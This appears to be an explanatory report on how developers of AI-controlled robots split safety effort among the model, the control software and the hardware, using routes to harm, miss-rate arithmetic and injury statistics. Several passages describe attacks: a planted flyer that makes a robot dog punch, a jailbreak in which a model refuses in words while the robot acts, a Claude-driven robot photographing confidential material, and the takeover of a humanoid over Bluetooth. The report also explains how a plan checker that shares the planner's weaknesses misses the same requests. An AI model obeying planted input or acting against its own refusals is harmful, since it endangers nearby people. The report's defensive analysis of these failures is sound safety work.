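# Dividing safety effort between the model, the control software and the physical limits of AI-controlled robots

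## The three layers of an AI-controlled robot and the spending decision

An AI-controlled robot is a machine whose movements depend on a large trained model instead of a fixed program. Most working robots still run fixed programs. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mainly machines that repeat one task. An AI-controlled robot accepts a request in ordinary language and works out how to carry it out. In some designs, a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, writes a plan and conventional software executes it. In others, a vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA model that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 as the company's most capable.

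AI-controlled robots make mistakes often enough to matter when they work near people. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes daily if it acts as intended 99% of the time. People can also misuse robots or break into them. A developer that wants to reduce harm can spend money on the model, the software between the model and the motors, or the hardware and its lowest-level controllers. How to divide a limited budget among these layers depends first on which failures each layer can stop.

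### From a spoken request to a moving arm

Suppose a care-home resident asks a robot to pour hot water into a mug. The robot's microphone and cameras turn the request and the scene into data. At this stage, the robot might fail to detect a hand beside the mug because of glare, or because someone is deliberately feeding false signals to the camera. Better or duplicated sensors, which belong to the physical layer, offer some protection, but any errors they miss affect every later step. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that small errors tend to grow on the way from perception to decision to movement because the software rarely passes along how uncertain it was.

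The model then plans to find the kettle, grip it, carry it to the mug and tilt it. If the resident had asked the robot to pour the water over a neighbour, the main defence would be refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. An innocent request can also lead to a bad plan. The mug may already be full, or someone's hand may be in the way, and the wording of the request would not reveal either problem.

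A guardrail is a separate check in the middleware layer, outside the model, that can block or change what the model proposes. It can examine the plan before the arm moves, but it works from the same imperfect picture of the room and only at that moment. The resident may reach for the mug a second after the plan has passed. Ma and colleagues consider a single check before execution fundamentally insufficient because the same action can be harmless or dangerous depending on the physical state when it happens. If a VLA model outputs movements with no written plan in between, the guardrail has to judge the movements themselves, which is harder than reading a list of steps.

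Next, the commands travel between programs on the robot. Many robots use a set of software called ROS 2, which commonly runs on a messaging standard called DDS. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, describes an intruder who gains access here and sends a false speed command, making the robot move faster than is safe. Refusal training would not help, because the model plays no part in the attack. Access control in the middleware could keep the intruder out, and a speed limit further down could make the false command harmless.

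The motor controllers, which turn commands into electric current, enforce that limit. They can cap speed and force whatever commands the rest of the system sends, and a stop circuit can halt the arm. The speed and force limits protect well against a blow from a swinging arm but do little about the hot water, because the robot can pour it slowly and gently onto someone's hand without exceeding them.

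The water example comes from George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, who is quoted in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), from the university's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab. Pappas argues that chatbots can treat certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous everywhere, while a robot has to judge when a reasonable request has become dangerous because of what is in the room. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, the founders of a new robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, note that even models that identify a risk in the abstract have gone on to act unsafely in concrete scenes.

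The habits a model learns as a chatbot also do not reliably carry over to a robot. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit launched in 2026, cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude steered a robot. When asked, Claude photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave the user the pictures, although it declines to disclose such secrets in text. One experiment cannot establish how common this is, but the way developers build VLA models gives some reason to expect it. In one common method, they take a model trained on images and text, reassign its least-used vocabulary items to represent movements, and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. These recordings teach the model to complete tasks but contain little about when to stop, unless someone adds examples of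 declining.

### What belongs to each layer

| Layer | Contents | Usual maker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model that turns instructions and sensor data into plans or actions, with the safety training given to it | A specialist AI company, or the robot maker |
| Middleware | All software between the model's output and the motor controllers, including plan checks, message passing, access control and updates | The robot maker, often building on shared software such as ROS 2 |
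| Physical | Motors, sensors, low-level controllers, speed and force limits, and stop circuits | The robot maker and its parts suppliers |

Roboticists often use "middleware" more narrowly, to mean only message passing. *SoK*, a review of humanoid-robot security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), uses it roughly that way and divides a humanoid into seven layers. Feng and colleagues use four. Their second layer holds the operating system, the drivers and the messaging software, and their fourth, the cloud, holds training facilities, shared datasets and the channel through which robots receive updates. The three-layer scheme puts training data with the model and updates with the middleware. The schemes also differ in where they place runtime checks on a model's actions, which Feng and colleagues group with the algorithms. Anyone comparing two developers' budgets would need to find out where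 each developer counts these checks, since the choice could move a large sum from one layer to another.

Feng and colleagues present their layers as one of several useful decompositions. All these schemes reflect the observation that a problem in one layer usually spreads to others.

In traditional engineering, safety concerns accidents, such as random faults and unintended hazards, while security concerns deliberate attacks. The distinction affects spending because the two developed as separate professions with separate standards, and a company may well have a team for each. On a robot, however, an accident and an attack can produce the same fault. Feng and colleagues give the example of a laser-ranging sensor that reports an obstacle where there is none, which can result from an attacker's light pulse or an unlucky reflection. A safeguard that catches the false obstacle helps in both cases,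 whereas an encrypted connection does nothing about reflections.

Robot safety engineering has widened in stages, and each stage produced its own standards. The oldest, which Feng and colleagues call functional safety, deals with component failures. Physical safety came with robots that share a workspace with people, and it limits force and pressure based on what a human body can bear. Behavioural safety, the newest and least settled, deals with robots that are in perfect working order but decide to do the wrong thing. Each kind of safety adds to the others and does not replace them, so a robot with a well-trained model still needs its interlocks.

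### What a safety budget buys

Most spending on the model layer goes to training examples. Alt and colleagues argue that safety training needs a great many rare cases because danger depends on the scene, and that generating realistic ones in quantity is an unsolved problem. Staging them with real robots is slow and expensive, and some, such as a toddler next to a boiling kettle, cannot ethically be staged at all. Simulation avoids the ethical problem, but a robot that behaves well in a simulated kitchen may not do so in a real one. Pappas and colleagues recommend putting written rules of conduct in the model's standing instructions, which is far cheaper than producing training data, but the model still has to recognise when a rule applies.

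Safety measures in the model layer can also make the model less useful, which is easier to overlook. Alt and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a test of AI agents on household tasks, in which making the model reason about safety before acting improved safety but substantially reduced what it could accomplish.

Middleware spending goes largely on engineers, who write plan checks, decide which programs may send which commands, and keep the update channel secure. Developers also pay for computing time. Part of a robot's AI has to run in fast control loops, so a monitor that takes several seconds to return a result is of little use once the arm is moving. Many developers also want to run the model on the robot itself, to avoid delays and lost connections. The monitor must then share the onboard processor with the model, or the developer must pay for a second processor. Testing is also a recurring expense.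 SafeWorld, a start-up that sells simulated safety tests for robots, advises customers to repeat them continuously because every software update can introduce new risks. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

For the physical layer, a developer buys brakes, duplicate sensors and safety-certified controllers. Under the functional-safety standards, engineers analyse the hazards and assign each safety function an integrity level, which limits how often it may fail. Higher levels cost more, but the larger expense may be lost work. Alt and colleagues observe that because existing standards aim to prevent forceful collisions, most jobs involving contact still need a safety fence, which rules out the close cooperation with people that an AI-controlled robot is supposed to offer. SafeWorld likewise says that companies unsure of their robots lose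 productivity by falling back on cages and speed limits.

These costs also scale differently. A developer pays for training data or an access-control system once, however many robots it sells, and then pays for maintenance, but it pays for a certified brake on every robot. Other things being equal, a company with fifty robots has more reason to rely on hardware than one with fifty thousand.

Not every company can spend on safety in all three layers. According to Rachman and colleagues, some firms make the brain, others the body, and a few attempt both. Figure AI builds both its Helix model and the humanoid that runs on it. Skild AI and Physical Intelligence concentrate on models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page describes that model family as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson,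 2026) reports that Nvidia, a chip supplier, also launched a product line called Halos for Robotics in June 2026. A robot maker that buys its model from another firm may be unable to retrain it. In that case, the company can only choose a supplier and divide the money between middleware and hardware, and it also faces the question of who is liable if the purchased model fails.

### How developers divide effort today

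No reliable public measurement appears to exist of how developers split safety spending among the model, the middleware and the hardware. Companies do not publish such accounts. Even if they did, the accounts would omit some of the largest costs, because when a robot runs at half speed for safety, the cost appears as lower output rather than as a safety expense.

The best-known figure for safety funding is a total that does not show how the money is divided among the three layers. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised, as of mid-2026, by companies building AI models for robots or humanoids that run them. It says that dedicated funding for the safety of these models, "to our knowledge, rounds to zero". The institute does not explain how it searched for safety funding, and it is raising money for work in this field.

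There are counterexamples, but they don't overturn the claim about proportion. SafeWorld announced $12.2 million in seed funding in October 2026, after the institute's count, but that is less than a tenth of one percent of $18.7 billion. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has identified the safety of robots that follow open-ended instructions as a critical challenge. It helped pay for the work by Pappas and colleagues, along with the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The word "dedicated" is a more serious weakness in the claim. The $18.7 billion includes whatever Figure AI or Skild AI spends on safety out of its own capital, which nobody has counted separately, and the comparison leaves out decades of investment in brakes, fences and force limits. The claim is therefore best read as being about outside money for research on the model layer,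 and it is plausible in that sense.

Feng and colleagues judge that companies put accurate algorithms and low cost first, and treat security as secondary or an afterthought. They offer this as background to their survey, without data, and the two earlier surveys they cite there date from 2017 and 2022, before the current generation of VLA models. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* suggests a reason: until regulators say who is liable for an AI robot's mistakes, market pressure will favour quick deployment over careful engineering.

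Research papers are easier to count than spending. Surve and colleagues screened 530 publications from 2015 to 2025 on the security of humanoid and service robots, and kept 89. About a third of those dealt with the messaging software ROS and DDS, making it one of the most studied subjects. There was far more research on attacks against the robots' AI than on defences. The reviewers found the upper layers, where the robot interprets what people want, weakly protected. The lower layers had fixes for particular problems but little that connected them. The reviewers also scored three commercial robots, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, on how well their defences covered 39 known attacks, weighted by risk. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

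That third reflects what academic security researchers have found interesting or convenient to study, not middleware's share of anyone's budget. ROS is very convenient to study because it is free and open. The reviewers searched for words such as "humanoid robot" together with "security" or "attack", and excluded industrial automation that lacked humanoid features. Their search would have missed most work on refusal training and much of the engineering behind force limits and emergency stops.

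Specialists also disagree about where additional money should go. In the GRASP Lab account, Pappas and colleagues want explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that teaches when an action is unsafe. Their co-author Alexander Robey explains that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could foresee most of the risks, but that AI-controlled robots meet too many situations for this to hold. The Oxford Martin School article instead recommends protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Each proposal handles some failures better than the other, since a brake does not detect scalding water, and training the model about scalding water does not help when a false command bypasses the model.

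## Tracing the routes to harm and how safeguards combine

No single safeguard handles every failure, so a developer can start by listing the possible routes to harm and noting which safeguards could block each one. A route to harm is a path from a first cause, such as a request, a network message or an error, to a robot movement that hurts someone.

The result is a table with a row for every route and a column for every safeguard. To fill in a cell, the developer traces the route from its first cause to the motors and checks whether it must pass through that safeguard. If it does not, the safeguard offers no protection on that route.

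### Six routes and the safeguards on them

The table below covers a robot with four safeguards. Its model has had safety training, a guardrail checks the model's plans, the messaging software authenticates commands (confirms that they come from a program allowed to send them), and the motor controllers limit speed and force. "Yes" means only that an attempt has to get past the safeguard, which may still let most attempts through.

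| Route | Model's safety training | Plan check | Message authentication | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text or sound planted in the surroundings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Message sent over the robot's network | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover of the robot's computer | No | No | No | Only if the computer cannot change them |
| Falsified sensor data | Only if other data reveal the error | Only if other data reveal the error | Only if the false data arrive as messages | Yes, unless they rely on the same sensor |
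| Ordinary request that is dangerous in context | Only if it covers judging the scene | Yes | No | Yes, against forceful movements |

Authentication does not stop harmful requests, because the resulting commands come from the robot's own software, which is authorized to issue them. For the same reason, it does not stop attacks in which someone plants text or sound for the robot to pick up.

To resist planted text, the model has to distinguish information about the world from instructions it should follow. This is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report from June 2026, describes a demonstration by VicOne, which sells robot security. A VLA model controlling a robot dog had been trained to make a heart gesture at one picture and a fighting pose at another.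 When the researchers added a printed flyer to the scene, the dog threw punches where it should have made the heart. The demonstration shows that this route to harm exists, but it was staged with only two trained gestures, so it doesn't show how often a commercial robot would fail.

Network messages are an older problem. CISA's *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker with network access and extensive knowledge of industrial robotics could partly control some robots' movements. It passes on advice to isolate such robots so that only someone on site could send a false message. But a robot from the manufacturer MiR exposed its internal ROS messages on all its network connections, including poorly secured wireless ones, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in a public register of software flaws. Chen, Der and colleagues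 at the University of California, Irvine, scanned the public internet for robots running ROS and found systems that anyone could reach.

Training the model also does not help against some flaws right next to it. Vulners, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists one from April 2026 in LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for running AI models on robots. The link between the server running the model and the robot had no authentication. The plan check may not stop an attack on that link either, depending on where the developer has put it. A check on the model's output misses a false command that enters further down, while a check at the last step before the motor controllers would catch commands from both sources. Moving an existing check can therefore cover another route with much less effort than adding a new safeguard.

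An intruder who takes over the robot's computer defeats more of the safeguards in the table than any other attacker. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a humanoid, Unitree's G1 EDU, from Bluetooth range and without a password. The attack gave Laflamme control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. An intruder with that control can switch off the model and the plan check, and can send commands under the robot's own credentials, so authentication accepts them. Speed and force limits still hold only if separate hardware enforces them. If the main computer can rewrite those limits, none of the safeguards in the table stops this intruder. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported in August that nobody had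 verified which software versions fixed the flaws. Unitree released an update on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

False sensor data can defeat both the model and the plan check, since they usually rely on the same data about the room. Force limits keep working if they depend on a measurement the attacker has not falsified, such as motor current.

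The hot-water example belongs in the last row. The physical limits are on that route too, but how much they help depends on the kind of harm. *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that can make a robot drop or crush what it holds. A cap on grip force can prevent the crushing but not the dropping.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can get through on most of these routes, at least in contests. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026, VicOne ran a contest with challenges on AI models, perception, cloud services, robot messaging and embedded systems. Sixteen teams recorded 25 successful solutions, and only one advanced challenge on embedded systems went unsolved. Organisers design such challenges to be solvable, so the results are not failure rates for robots on sale.

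### Sum, minimum and maximum

The table shows where each safeguard acts but not how much protection several of them give together. Economists worked on a similar problem long before AI-controlled robots existed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, was writing about public goods, things that benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. The usual assumption was that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. If x1 and x2 are two efforts, the system works with a probability P(F) that rises with F, and F can take three forms:

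- Total effort: F = x1 + x2
- Weakest link: F = min(x1, x2)
- Best shot: F = max(x1, x2)

Varian illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work its builders put in, total effort applies. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, only the minimum counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, best shot applies. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three.

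Most of Varian's paper is about separate parties who would each like someone else to pay, which matters when several firms build one robot. A single owner has nobody to free-ride on, so the three forms describe what the owner gets for its money. If the owner values a working system at v, and a unit of effort costs c1 on one part and c2 on the other, Varian's formulas for the best joint outcome apply directly.

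Under both total effort and best shot, the owner should spend only on the cheaper part and stop when v × P′(F) equals the smaller of c1 and c2, where P′(F) is the extra reliability gained from one more unit of F. Under the weakest-link form, effort on one part alone is wasted, so the owner has to raise both together and stop when v × P′(F) = c1 + c2. Because each unit of F costs more than under the other two forms, a sensible owner settles for lower reliability. A third link would add its own cost to the sum.

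### A robot with invented miss rates

A robot mixes these forms, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts reaching it that it fails to stop. In this example, the miss rate is 0.2 for the model, 0.3 for the plan check, 0.9 for message authentication and 0.5 for the physical limits. The rate for authentication is high because most programs on this robot accept commands from any source.

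A harmful request has to get past the model, the plan check and the physical limits. If safeguards fail independently, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3% of harmful requests succeed. A false network message has to get past only authentication and the physical limits, so 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of them succeed. The model is the best safeguard on the robot, but it doesn't reduce this second figure because false network messages bypass it.

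| Change to the robot | Harmful requests that succeed | Network messages that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Halve the model's miss rate | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Halve authentication's miss rate | 0.03 | 0.225 |
| Halve the physical limits' miss rate | 0.015 | 0.225 |

Safeguards on the same route back each other up, and they combine in the total-effort form because multiplying miss rates is the same as adding their logarithms. If the effort x of a safeguard is the negative natural logarithm of its miss rate, the model contributes 1.61, the plan check 1.20 and the physical limits 0.69. The total is F = 3.51, so the share of requests stopped is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), or 0.97. The network route has an F of only 0.80. Halving any safeguard's miss rate adds the same 0.69 to F, so a developer should work on the safeguard whose miss rate is easiest to halve, which may not be the worst one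 on the route.

Safeguards on separate routes do not back each other up in this way. An attacker who can use either route will pick the network, where F is lowest, and will succeed 45% of the time. Halving the model's miss rate leaves that figure at 45%, because the money spent on the model strengthens a route that was already better protected.

That conclusion depends on the attacker being free to choose a route. A care-home resident who asks the robot to scald a neighbour probably has no idea how to send a false speed command, and in its alert CISA assumes an attacker with both network access and specialist knowledge. Accidents involve no choice of route. Where each cause stays on its own route, the total harm is the sum of the harms from each route, weighted by how often that route is used.

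Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot faces 100 harmful requests and 2 false network messages in a year. It will make 100 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.45 = 3.9 harmful movements. Halving the model's miss rate cuts this to 2.4, whereas halving the miss rate of authentication cuts it only to 3.45. If all 102 attempts came through the network instead, there would be about 46 harmful movements, and further spending on the model would prevent none of them. The best budget therefore differs between the two cases, even though the robot and its safeguards are the same. Two of the most important facts for a developer are how often each route is used and whether real attackers switch routes.

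### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying miss rates is only correct if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a request that gets past the planning model is no more likely than any other to get past the plan checker. This is doubtful because the checker is often a language model too. It may have been trained on similar data, or even be the same model with different instructions, and both use the same camera image. A request worded harmlessly enough to mislead the planning model may well mislead the checker.

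If the checker misses 0.8 of the harmful requests that the planner has missed, the share that succeeds is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, not 0.03. In terms of F, the checker's contribution drops from 1.20 to 0.22, a loss of more than four-fifths. An ordinary test could easily fail to reveal this, because the checker can still have a miss rate of 0.3 on a broad set of harmful requests that includes those the model would have refused anyway. On the robot, the checker's main job is to deal with requests the model has let through, so the developer should test it on those.

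In the extreme case, the checker misses everything the planner misses, so the pair is no better than the planner alone and the share that succeeds is 0.10. This is the best-shot form, in which only the stronger safeguard counts. Two safeguards on one route therefore fall between total effort and best shot, depending on how much their failures overlap. Dependence can also help the developer. A checker trained specifically on the planner's mistakes might miss only a tenth of them, and the share would fall to 0.01.

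In a common-cause failure, one fault or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers have dealt with such failures for decades in power stations and chemical plants, where duplicating equipment is the obvious way to make a system more reliable. Suppose a robot has two identical brakes, and each fails to engage once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both brakes would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a bad batch of springs or a mistake in the maintenance manual can disable both.

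A common way to calculate this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from a cause that the units share. If q is the failure rate of one unit, both fail at a rate of about βq + ((1 − β)q)². With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or roughly once in 925 attempts. This is about eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, which represents the shared cause, and a third identical brake would not reduce that term.

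Engineers therefore try to lower β before they add more units. They put the units in different places, give them separate power supplies, choose designs that work on different principles, and have different people build and test them. For a plan check, this could mean replacing a second language model with a program that calculates whether the arm's path crosses a person's position. The program would have its own weaknesses, such as not accounting for hot water, but it would be unlikely to fail because of the same wording. Estimating β is harder for AI models than for brakes and valves, where engineers can draw on long records of similar parts. A developer pairing two recent AI models has no such record and has to measure the overlap directly.

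Physical safeguards can also share a weakness with the software above them. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) describes a safety controller made by SICK that still had its default login details, so anyone who knew them could disable safety features. A developer who gave that controller its own column in the table, with a miss rate based on mechanical faults, would have badly overestimated its protection against an intruder. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, has a related problem. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and send its emergency-stop command without logging in. Another flaw allowed an attacker on the network to cut off the real operator. If the operator's only means of stopping the robot ran over that connection, the operator could then neither steer nor stop it. Spain's cybersecurity agency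 reported no fix.

A common cause can also affect a whole fleet. Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026) reports that every Yarbo robot mower had the same built-in password, which gave access over the internet to the cameras and controls of several thousand machines. Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness: a credential taken from one vacuum could be used to command others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found it tested it on two vacuums bought for the purpose, and Shark fixed it in July 2026. A worn brake injures people one robot at a time, so the maker can respond after the first case, but the first attack using a shared password may affect thousands of robots at once. Miss rates calculated for a single robot do not capture this difference, so a developer with a large fleet should record, for each route to harm, how many robots a single occurrence would affect.

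### How often the routes come into use

The best records of harm from robots are accident statistics. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

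The table's six routes don't cover a worker who reaches into a live machine to clear a jam. That case needs a seventh row, in which the model's training, the plan check and message authentication may all be useless. For conventional industrial robots, Layne advises keeping people out of the guarded area, and cutting the power completely and locking it off before any non-routine work. These precautions cost little compared with training a model, but a developer who drew up the table by thinking only about AI and hackers would leave them out.

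Injuries are far more common than deaths, and many have nothing to do with how the robot moves. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,076 claims in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power at the time, and safeguards in the three layers would not have prevented most of these cases.

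Counting injuries can lead a developer to different priorities from adding up their cost, as the Ohio claims also show. The median claim cost $532 and the average $7,718. Six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total. A route that leads to rare but severe injuries can therefore deserve more money than one that often leads to bruises. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which Suresh and colleagues tentatively credit in part to new safety standards. They count claims rather than claims per robot, so the fall is not an exact measure of how dangerous each robot was.

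Other counts fit the same pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these, or 30%, compared with 6% of the Ohio claims. The US reports are more recent than the Ohio claims and cover only severe injuries, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. Still, many AI-controlled robots are mobile, and mobile robots cause different injuries. They mainly broke legs and feet, while stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

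These statistics mostly describe factory robots that ran fixed programs. Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. The published categories cover the type of injury, the machine and the work under way, but not attacks or a model's bad decisions. An injury caused by an attacker's false command would probably appear as contact with equipment.

The nearest thing to a count of attacks is a list of known weaknesses. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, started one for robots because attacks on robots could injure or kill people, a more serious harm than the loss of privacy usual in computing. The MiR and SICK records above came from it. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to DEF CON, launched a larger open database covering robots, drones and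 the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| All 1,134 assessed | Attacker must touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 specific to robots | Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
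| 255 specific to robots | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| 255 specific to robots | Could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

The 65.5% figure is more relevant to a robot maker than the 79.1% figure, because fewer than a quarter of the records behind the 79.1% are specific to robots. In about two-thirds of the known robot flaws, the attacker either faced no login or could bypass it, which supports taking the network and takeover rows seriously. The rate of recorded fixes is also low compared with 90% for AI software, although some of the 128 flaws with no recorded fix may have been fixed. A robot maker that plans to rely on patching should ask whether its suppliers issue patches.

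The database has commercial ties to VicOne, which helped to build it. According to a description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory also organised the group's DEF CON event. These ties call for more caution about the 81 flaws with serious physical effects, because that figure rests on the group's own judgement and not on attacks that anyone has carried out. They are no reason to distrust the count of records, which anyone can check because the database is open.

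A more basic limit is that a list of flaws is weak evidence of how often people exploit them. The list depends on which products researchers examine, and one robot that is cheap to buy and easy to take apart can account for a dozen records. Harmful requests are also likely to be under-represented, because a vulnerability record normally describes a defect in a particular product. That format does not suit a model that agrees to a bad request in one conversation and declines it in the next.

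A developer who doesn't know the frequencies can still work out how large they would have to be to change the decision. In the invented example, halving the model's miss rate prevents 0.015 harmful movements per harmful request, while halving authentication's miss rate prevents 0.225 per false network message. Ignoring costs, improving the model therefore prevents more harmful movements if harmful requests outnumber false messages by more than 15 to 1 and nobody switches routes. If the plan check shares the planner's weaknesses and continues to miss 0.8 of what the planner misses, the threshold drops to about 6 to 1, because the safeguards after the model catch fewer of its mistakes. No published count shows which side of either threshold a real robot falls on, but a developer could start to estimate the ratio from its own logs of refused requests and rejected messages.

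## Measuring what safety training of the model prevents

In the worked example, the model missed 20% of harmful requests. In published tests, real models miss from about 6% to 98%, depending on the model, the wording of the requests and what the testers count as a failure. Before using one of these figures in a budget calculation, a developer needs to know how the testers measured it.

### What the model has to judge

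Suppose a hospital robot hands a patient a packet of pills labeled with another patient's name. The pills could kill the patient. The arm moves as it would with the right packet, the commands come from authorized software, and the grip stays within its force limit, so checks on motion, authorization and force would not catch the mistake. Catching it requires reading the label and understanding why the name matters. Usually only the model can do this, although a guardrail can too if it contains its own AI model.

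To make a chatbot safer, developers collect harmful requests and reward the model for declining them, which teaches it to recognise dangerous wording. A VLA model instead produces movements, which it mostly learns from recordings that contain little about when to stop. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers try to make up for this by choosing the training data and rewards more carefully, having people correct the robot as it works, or penalising unsafe movements.

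A model can also refuse a request in words while the robot carries it out. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list this mismatch among three weaknesses that let them use verbal prompts to make robots break their safety rules. A test that checks only the model's verbal reply would count such a case as a success for refusal training.

### Training a model to move safely

Training on actions penalises the model when the robot does something unsafe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, describe their method as the first systematic attempt to do this for VLA models. They started by listing violations that a computer can detect in a simulated home, such as touching a lit stove or knocking over fragile things while reaching for something else. They then used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes to find situations in which existing models go wrong. These included narrow corners,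 obstacles that the robot had seen but that were no longer in view, and a knife balanced on an edge.

Next, they retrained the model by trial and error. Each violation adds 1 to a running cost, and the training looks for the model that earns the most reward for completing tasks while keeping the expected cost C of each kind of violation i under a limit b:

maximise E[R] subject to E[Cᵢ] ≤ bᵢ

The training minimises −R + Σ λᵢCᵢ. The penalty weight λᵢ increases for as long as the robot exceeds the limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the model in new scenes, in scenes with altered appearance, and on tasks that the robot might be unable to complete.

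They compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that also uses trial and error but rewards only task performance.

| Simulated task | Completed, FLaRe | Completed, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

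The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often than before. This is a large improvement, but the remaining 16.42% is not a miss rate. A calculation along a route to harm needs the share of attempts that go wrong, and the cost doesn't give that, because one attempt with eight violations adds as much to it as eight attempts with one violation each. On the hardest task, the cost was still about eight per attempt.

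None of the three tasks involves a harmful request either, so the result does not show whether the robot would refuse to fetch a knife for someone who has said they plan to stab someone. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that action-level training of this kind does not by itself establish that a robot will respect privacy, obey only authorized people or use its memory safely.

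*VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA on two other grounds. Retraining takes a great deal of computing, and a penalty makes safety a soft objective that enough reward can outweigh. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, address the second problem. A limit on average cost permits an occasional disaster if the other attempts go well, so they train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the worst moment still ahead from any given state s. Leaving out a discount for later moments, the quantity is:

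V(s) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ(sₜ)

Here ℓ is a safety margin, positive while the robot is safe and negative during a violation. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from state s if it follows the safest policy. If an arm is moving too fast to stop before it hits a glass one centimetre away, V is already negative, even though the arm has not touched anything yet.

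The model learns only to complete the task in states that the critic rates as having a safe way forward, and only to get back to safety in all others. The critic needs a safety rating for every camera frame, which would take people far too long to supply, so Tayal and Nambi have another AI model rate each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. They then calibrate these ratings against a single label per attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened.

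In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's cost was 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's. The share of attempts that reached the goal without any violation rose by 13 percentage points on average, but only to between 32% and 68%. Tayal and Nambi name validation on physical robots as a next step. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the model on predicted video of the results of its actions, so that it can learn from collisions without causing them.

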